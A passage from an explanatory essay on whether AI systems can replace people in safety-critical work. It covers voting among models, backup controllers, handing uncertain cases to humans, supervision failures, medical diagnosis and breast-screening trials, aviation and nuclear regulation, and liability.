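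A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) helps explain why extra voters add so little. If the average correlation between voters' errors is *ρ*, the share of correct votes among *N* voters varies as much as it would among *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.3, the share varies as much among 100 voters as it would among about three independent ones.

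A checker that works in a completely different way may be more useful than another model. For example, a program that compares every dose with a fixed maximum for the patient's weight won't misread a doctor's note the way a language model might. It catches only overdoses, but does so even when every model makes the same mistake.

### A million steps without an error

Voting among copies of one model can still work well if the model's mistakes are mostly random slips. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system built on this principle and tested on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1).

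The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Its error rate was on the order of one in a thousand moves, so it had essentially no chance of completing the puzzle unaided. MAKER handled each move separately:

1. It gave the model the strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position.
2. It discarded any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, since these were signs that the model had become confused.
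3. It kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then used that answer as the starting point for the next move.

If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer is the first to lead by *k* votes with probability

*pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*)

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the error rate falls from one in a thousand moves to one in a billion. The chance of any error in the whole puzzle is then about one in a thousand. When the researchers ran the system, it made every move correctly, using more than three million calls to the model.

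The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. A short list of discs describes the whole state of the puzzle, each move has one right answer, and a computer can easily tell whether two answers match. The system can also ask for as many votes as it needs, because nothing irreversible happens while it collects them. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code could solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test whether a model could carry out a very long plan.

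The method also requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. Suppose the model misunderstands a step and gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Voting until one answer leads by three then reduces the chance of getting that step right to 23%. Even in this puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers removed some of these shared errors.

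The safety-critical tasks most like this puzzle are written procedures with checkable steps, such as following a reactor shutdown checklist or converting a prescription into infusion pump settings. But ordinary software can often carry out such well-defined steps, and engineers can verify it more easily than a language model. A language model adds more when the input is messy, such as a doctor's free-text note, but an ambiguous abbreviation in the note could mislead every vote in the same way. Driving is even less like the puzzle, because the scene changes while the votes come in and a driver often has several acceptable choices.

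### A simple controller in reserve

Another approach, a form of runtime assurance, lets a learned controller act only while a simpler one could still prevent an accident. Suppose that a neural network steers a warehouse robot at 2 metres per second. If the brakes take 0.1 seconds to act and then slow the robot at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2.2 metres to stop. A short program can measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and brake whenever that distance falls to 2.2 metres, whatever the network's output. An engineer can then prove that the robot won't hit a stationary obstacle, without having to prove anything about the network.

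The US Air Force uses a similar design on F-16 fighters, with a pilot in place of the network. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, perhaps because the pilot has passed out, an automatic system rolls it upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

The proof for the robot holds only if its distance sensor works. As with Waymo's checking layer, a backup is a much weaker safeguard if it relies on the learned system to detect people. The backup also needs an action that is safe in every situation. Braking is usually safe for a warehouse robot, but stopping a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure could kill the patient.

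In traffic, it is also hard to decide when the backup should take over. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) uses an override that acts only when the original driving network would eventually crash but a different action could still return the car to safety. In simulated city driving, the override cut safety incidents by 48%, or about 0.3 of a nine, while largely preserving how well the car drove.

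However, this override is also learned. Neural networks estimate which situations are safe and which are recoverable, and another learned component supplies the corrections. The mathematical guarantee holds only if these estimates are right. A simpler backup would be easier to verify, but it might brake too often to be practical in traffic.

### Handing over the doubtful cases

A model can also pass the cases it is unsure about to a person. This lowers the error rate on the cases it keeps, but it lowers coverage, the share of cases the model handles. Suppose a model reads 10,000 scans and its developers rank the scans by the model's confidence. A doctor reads the least certain ones and is wrong 2% of the time.

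| Coverage | Model's errors | Model's error rate | Doctor's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 4% | 0 | 400 |
| 95% | 200 | 2.1% | 10 | 210 |
| 80% | 35 | 0.44% | 40 | 75 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 100 | 105 |
| 0% | 0 | – | 200 | 200 |

In this invented example, the best arrangement makes far fewer errors than either the model or the doctor would alone. Handing over more cases eventually increases errors, because the doctor starts to receive scans that the model reads more accurately. The model should hand over a case only when it is more likely than the doctor to get it wrong.

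The doctor's assumed error rate is probably too low, since scans that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. If the doctor were wrong on 10% of the 2,000 least certain scans, total errors at 80% coverage would rise from 75 to 235. The model also makes some errors with high confidence. It still makes five at 50% coverage, and it may be confidently wrong much more often in an unfamiliar situation.

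Disagreement between models can also signal uncertainty. In Tieman and Markou's tests, ordinary groups of five models reached a majority on about 84% of questions, and about 15% of those majority answers were wrong. Under a stricter rule that required four models to agree, the more diverse groups answered fewer questions than ordinary ones because they disagreed more, but their answers were right about as often. The benchmarks include very difficult questions, so these error rates are a poor guide to routine work.

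### The person who watches

Many systems also have a person watching for errors the machine misses. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, which are tasks people do badly. People are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice and an up-to-date understanding of the situation, which an operator who has only been watching may lack. As the automation improves, the operator gets less practice and is left with the cases the machine couldn't handle.

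Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied the first problem in the 1940s because radar operators were missing signals. He had people watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps. Occasionally it jumped twice as far, and they were supposed to press a key each time it did. They missed about a sixth of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that.

Rare errors are also easier to miss than common ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers looked for tools in simulated baggage images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

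If supervisors behave the same way, they will cancel part of any improvement in the machine. Suppose a system improves from one error in ten cases to one in a hundred. At the miss rates from the experiment, the errors that get past the supervisor would fall from 1.6% to 0.3% of cases, about a fivefold improvement instead of tenfold. Replacing the supervisor with a second machine would avoid this problem, but the two machines might make the same errors.

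Supervision can fail, as it did in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the street. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software didn't correctly predict her path or brake in time. A safety driver was behind the wheel to prevent such a crash, but the NTSB found that the driver had been looking at a phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the car hit her. The NTSB also blamed Uber for not adequately supervising its safety drivers.

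Supervision works better when the person has time to act and a reason to stay alert. An operator may have an hour to deal with a slowly overheating tank, but a car at 65 mph travels about 145 metres in five seconds. Airports keep baggage screeners alert by inserting images of fake weapons among the real scans, which also shows how many each screener misses. A hospital could have a doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer, so the model can't influence the doctor's first judgement. That preserves much of the benefit of a second opinion but saves little of the doctor's time.

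It often makes more sense for the machine to supervise the person. Automatic emergency braking monitors a human's driving and intervenes only when a crash is close. Boredom doesn't affect the system, and the driver stays in practice. But the system assists the driver rather than replacing them.

Whether a supervised system counts as replacing people depends mainly on who has to detect problems. If someone must watch each machine all the time, the job has changed but the person is still there. If the machine can alert a person when it needs help, as Waymo's cars do, one person can serve many machines, so the system has replaced most of the people, though it still needs the rest.

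The people who remain may find the job harder. In the scan example, the hospital would need doctors only for the hardest fifth of cases. Trainee doctors would also see few of the straightforward scans from which they now learn to recognise what is normal.

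## Does the driving result carry over to medicine, aviation and other work?

Waymo's safety record is due partly to its software and partly to the nature of driving. A fleet can drive hundreds of millions of miles in a few years, and the company knows within seconds when a car hits something. Simulators reproduce the movement of vehicles well. Most crashes hurt few people, and a car that can't work out what to do can usually stop. Other jobs have some of these advantages but rarely all of them.

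| Work | How often people do it | When mistakes show | Simulators | Harm from one failure | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Constantly | Within seconds | Good for vehicles, weaker for people | Usually a few people | Stop |
| Diagnosis | Constantly | Often months later, or never | Written cases without a real patient | One patient | Order a test or ask a doctor |
| Surgery | Often | Minutes for bleeding, months for some other harms | Poor for living tissue | One patient | Pause, though not during heavy bleeding |
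| Flying an airliner | Often, but emergencies are rare | Usually at once | Very good for flight, weaker for confusing emergencies | Up to hundreds of people | Hold or divert, but the aircraft must still land |
| Air traffic control | Constantly | At once, if aircraft come too close | Good for traffic, weaker for unusual radio calls | Up to hundreds of people | Stop departures, but keep guiding aircraft in the air |
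| Nuclear operation | Constantly, but emergencies are very rare | At once for many faults, much later for hidden ones | Very good for accidents that engineers planned for | Potentially a whole region | Shut down, but keep cooling the fuel |

Showing that an AI system is no worse than people can take much longer in aviation than in driving, because flights accumulate more slowly than road miles. At the airlines' recent rate of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, an AI pilot would need about 17 million flights without a fatal accident to show that it does no worse. An airline making 1,000 flights a day would take 46 years to fly that many. The same comparison for road deaths requires 250 million miles without a death, a distance Waymo's fleet can cover in a little over a year.

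Surgeons operate often enough to build a record, but a new surgical robot starts with almost none. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested a robot trained on recordings of operations. Without human control, it clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders, succeeding every time. Eight successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. The organs also came from dead animals, so the test involved no bleeding or movement from breathing.

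Diagnosis provides plenty of cases to learn from and a good fallback, since a system can usually order another test or ask a doctor. Its weak point is feedback, because a patient sent home with an early tumour may not return for years, or may go to another hospital.

### What simulated patients leave out

Microsoft's researchers avoided the slow feedback by using old cases with known answers. Their system, MAI-DxO, works through a case in stages. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes an "orchestrator" that coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts. The panel decides what to ask the patient, orders tests and revises its hypotheses as the results arrive.

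Researchers tested MAI-DxO, Microsoft AI's diagnostic system, on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One program released facts about the patient only when the system or a doctor requested them, and another graded the final diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Science* that October, reports that MAI-DxO was 83% accurate, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* reports that physicians without references solved only 22% of the hard cases.

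One example from an earlier version shows what the panel adds. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected an antibiotic, ordered $3,431 worth of tests, including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser first. The simulated patient admitted drinking it, though a real patient might have denied it, and MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis for $795.

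Most of the performance comes from the underlying model, though, rather than the panel. In the 2025 study, o3 scored 78.6% without the panel and 81.9% with it. Сизов (2026) similarly reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that much of the improvement in the newer study came from stronger underlying models. This supports the optimists, because it means general improvements in language models carry over to diagnosis.

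The comparison was not entirely fair to the physicians, who were generalists working alone on cases they would normally send to a specialist or discuss with colleagues. MAI-DxO may therefore be much better than one general physician but no better than a good hospital team, which is what a patient with a hard-to-diagnose illness needs.

The hard cases also left out people who were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the 2025 study could not measure false alarms. A system that does well on sick patients can still raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a system recognises a serious disease in 90% of the people who have it and wrongly suspects it in 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. The hospital would have to investigate all 585, and some of the tests carry risks.

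If the system ordered a test that the original doctors had not done, the program made up a plausible result. Nobody had to wait for a scanner or have a painful biopsy, and no patient's health depended on the diagnosis. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

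Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covers a study in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on 76 real emergency cases from one hospital. Researchers graded its diagnoses at three points between a patient's arrival and admission. But the model worked from records of patients whom doctors and nurses had already examined, so the study doesn't show what would happen without those staff.

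Language models may do worse at the start of a medical case than at the end. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that models were accurate at the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible explanations beforehand. A doctor who leaves a disease off that list may never order the test that would reveal it.

Doctors don't always do better when they use an accurate model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% on written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This is an argument for replacing the doctor in some tasks, because a doctor who overrules a better system makes the result worse. The argument is weak so far, because whoever wrote the cases had already decided which facts to include.

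Performance can also fall when a system is used in ordinary hospitals. Sánchez describes a widely deployed model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers checked it, it ranked a patient who developed sepsis as higher risk than one who didn't only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Breast screening with one reader or none

The best trial evidence in medicine comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one. According to Sánchez, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while the radiologists' reading workload fell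 by 44%.

The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a 12% lower rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial gives good evidence that AI-supported screening didn't miss many more of these cancers, but doesn't establish that it missed fewer.

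Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up afterwards. Later screening would probably have found most of the other 65, but some may have been growing too slowly to ever harm anyone. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, so it doesn't show how much the extra detection helped.

In MASAI, AI replaced the second reader of most mammograms. This accounts for almost all of the work saved, since giving nine women in ten one reader instead of two would cut readings by 45%. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, which is why the first author, Jessie Gommers, told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

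In a trial called AITIC, no person read the low-risk mammograms. cancer.fr (2026) reports that workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but the number of women called back for more tests rose by 14.8%. With standard digital mammograms, there were about eight extra recalls for each extra cancer found. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, detection and recall rates stayed about the same, so a hospital can't assume that a result from one kind of scanner will hold for another.

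Newer software may not catch more of the cancers that screening misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one product on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share was 44.5%, against 45.0% for the older version. Some interval cancers are probably invisible on the earlier image, and only a different kind of scan or more frequent screening would help with those.

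### Systems that act without a clinician

Regulators have already authorised some medical AI to act alone. In 2018 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, authorised a system that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In the trial behind that decision, which Sánchez describes, the system tested 900 people with diabetes. It detected 87.2% of those who had the damage and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't. No specialist checked its answers before patients received them.

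An aircraft system that missed about one problem in eight would be unacceptable. The same miss rate is easier to accept in diabetic eye screening because the disease usually progresses slowly, the patient can have another photograph next year, and a false alarm leads only to an appointment with an eye doctor. Many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination.

European clearances for autonomous imaging cover mostly normal scans. ChestLink got permission in 2022 to read chest X-rays without a radiologist, according to *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. The Berlin company Vara received a similar certificate for mammograms in September 2026. Its software can report an examination as clearly normal without human review, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). A person still has to review the remaining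 mammograms.

An AI system from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions in Utah. When the pilot began in January 2026, doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system acted alone. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error would show only that the error rate is probably below 1.2%. Renewing a drug is much safer than choosing one, since the patient has already taken it and the system can pass any doubtful request to a doctor. But a patient's kidneys may have worsened since the last prescription, and a short conversation might not reveal that.

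Utah's medical board wanted the state's AI prescription pilot halted (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). Instead, by October the experiment had grown to include pilots from Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

### Why there are still so many radiologists

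In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because within five or perhaps ten years software would read scans better than they could. Developers did focus on radiology, which accounted for 76% of the 1,430 AI devices authorised by the FDA up to December 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

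Demand for radiologists nevertheless increased. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, 48% higher than in 2015.

Mousa also cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as advising other doctors, talking to patients and teaching. If AI cut the reading time by 44%, as in MASAI, total work would fall by 16%. If doctors then ordered 20% more scans and the other work grew in proportion, radiologists would be as busy as before.

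This shows that a decade of better image recognition didn't reduce the need for radiologists, even in a field with digital data and clear benchmarks. It isn't strong evidence that software can't replace them, because most of the authorised products look for one or a few findings and leave the report to a person, and the systems that clear scans on their own are new and cover a small part of the job.

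### Why regulators could certify an autopilot

Aircraft had autopilots long before cars could drive themselves, but those autopilots use conventional software. To hold an altitude, an autopilot compares the measured altitude with the chosen one and moves the control surfaces according to a fixed equation. Engineers can calculate how the aircraft will respond across its range of speeds and weights, and trace each line of code to a written requirement. For the most critical software, they must also show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. When an autopilot disconnects, the pilots take over.

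Automatic landing works in the same way. A British Trident made the first automatic landing on a passenger flight in 1965. Radio beams from the ground guided it down and an instrument measured its height, so it didn't have to recognise the runway. Installing the beams at airports replaced a hard perception problem with simple measurement, but doing the same on every city street would be impractical.

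Machine learning is useful where aircraft have no radio beams to guide them. In 2020 Airbus finished a project in which an A350 taxied, took off and landed automatically using cameras and image recognition. Airbus made about 450 flights just to collect video for the project. In a far more demanding test in 2023, software trained by reinforcement learning flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a human pilot, and the safety pilots on board never had to take over during the fights. These tests are good evidence that a neural network can fly an aircraft, but they provide little evidence about whether it could meet aviation's billion-hour target.

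Aviation regulators in Europe and the US are starting with modest uses. EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist a person or work together with one. Developers must define the operating domain, show that the training data represent it, and freeze the network before approval so it can't keep learning in flight. The FAA's 2024 roadmap also separates AI that has finished learning from AI that keeps changing, and recommends gaining experience with low-risk uses first. Neither document includes a route for a learned system to replace an airline pilot.

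ACAS X, a collision-warning system, shows how far a regulator might go in accepting behaviour that no engineer wrote by hand. Engineers gave a computer a model of how aircraft move and set penalties for collisions and needless warnings. The computer worked out the best advice for each situation and stored it in a large table. Engineers can inspect the table and test it in millions of simulated encounters. This is easier than checking a neural network that processes camera images, because the table's inputs are a few measurements, such as the other aircraft's distance and height.

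### One pilot, or nobody aboard

Many small aircraft, including some business jets and cargo planes, already fly with one pilot, but US airlines must have at least two. As a halfway step, manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other rests. A study for EASA concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The problems included the flying pilot falling asleep or becoming ill, the resting pilot needing time to wake up fully, and the loss of a second person to catch mistakes.

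Most of these problems concern people, so a better autopilot would solve only some of them. An autopilot that could land the aircraft by itself would help if the lone pilot collapsed, and Garmin's Autoland can already do this in some small aircraft. It picks an airport, radios controllers and lands, and first did so in a real emergency near Denver in December 2025. Autoland is conventional software, and flying to the nearest suitable runway is a much narrower job than an airline pilot's.

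Cargo aircraft are a natural place to try removing the pilot because they carry no passengers, although a large freighter could still kill many people on the ground. In November 2023, Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a small freight plane, for 12 minutes in California with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised. The company plans to seek certification under existing FAA rules, without asking for exemptions.

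Delivery drones have got much further because they weigh little and carry nobody. Zipline, which flies medical supplies and other goods, passed a million commercial deliveries in 2024. Its drones are small and carry parachutes, which limits the harm from each failure, so the company could gain experience that no regulator would let it gain with an uncrewed airliner.

### AI as an adviser in nuclear plants

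Nuclear plants use machine-learning systems as advisers. At Diablo Canyon in California, for example, a language model helps staff search technical documents. Licensed operators run the reactors, and conventional protection systems shut them down when necessary.

Nuclear regulators in the US, Britain and Canada explained their caution about AI in a joint 2024 paper. Existing standards were not written with AI in mind, and engineers have no accepted way to calculate an AI component's probability of failure, which a plant's safety analysis requires. The regulators therefore recommend designing plants to stay safe even if the AI is wrong, for instance by using conventional systems to limit what the AI can do.

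The conditions in the table support this caution. Operators can practise on excellent simulators, but real emergencies are too rare to show whether a system trained on the same simulators would handle them. Replacing operators also offers less benefit than replacing drivers, because a plant worth billions needs only a few operators per shift, and the savings would be small compared with the cost of an accident.

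### Liability, licences and the rest of the job

Even if AI could fly planes and treat patients flawlessly, US airlines would still have to put two pilots in each cockpit. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, and trial programs in Utah can operate only because state officials waived those requirements and the FDA signalled that it wouldn't intervene.

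Approval doesn't always allow a product to replace people, either. Germany's breast-screening programme requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A certificate lets Vara sell software that clears mammograms without a radiologist, but the screening rules would have to change before a clinic in that programme could replace both radiologists with it.

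Liability is simpler for driverless taxis than for hospitals. Waymo develops and runs its cars, so an injured person knows whom to sue. Sánchez notes that an identified clinician is responsible for a human diagnosis, but when a hospital uses another company's software, responsibility is spread among the developer, the hospital and the user. A doctor who must answer for the software's mistakes has good reason to check every result, which removes much of the saving from using it.

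Developers can take on the liability themselves, and the maker of the retinopathy system carries malpractice insurance for it. Errors then have to be rare enough for revenue to cover the damages. If a company earns $4 for each prescription renewal and would owe $1 million for a death, one death in 250,000 renewals would use up all its revenue. A single software fault could also produce thousands of claims at once, which insurers find harder to cover than the scattered mistakes of individual doctors. In the EU, a revised law that applies from 9 December 2026 counts software as a product, so injured people can claim against its developer without proving negligence.

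People who expect these barriers to fall can point to the flight engineer, once the third person in an airliner's cockpit. The US pilots' union campaigned to keep a third crew member, but in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of airliners, and the job gradually disappeared. American states similarly rewrote their traffic laws to allow cars without drivers. Shortages of doctors add pressure, since patients may prefer software to a long wait. If a system clearly made fewer mistakes than doctors, courts might also ask why a hospital hadn't used it.

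There are good reasons to doubt this will happen everywhere. When airlines removed flight engineers from the cockpit, two pilots remained to handle whatever the automation couldn't. Removing the last pilot or doctor leaves nobody to do the work beyond flying or diagnosis, such as deciding what to do about a violent passenger, and no benchmark for either task measures that work.

Permission also depends on more than the average record, as Waymo's ban from California's freeways showed. In fields with less exposure, a developer may need permission to operate before it can show good performance. The two-pilot rule and the nuclear regulators' caution partly reflect this uncertainty about performance, so both should ease if somebody finds a way to reduce it. Better performance would do less to change a rule that protects a profession's income, or a patient's wish to hear bad news from a person.

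AI will probably get permission to do parts of jobs before whole jobs, as it has for clearing normal mammograms and renewing prescriptions. These tasks are narrow, doubtful cases go to a person, and there is usually time to correct an error. A clinic that lets software clear half of its mammograms needs fewer radiologist hours for screening, even if no software can do a radiologist's whole job.
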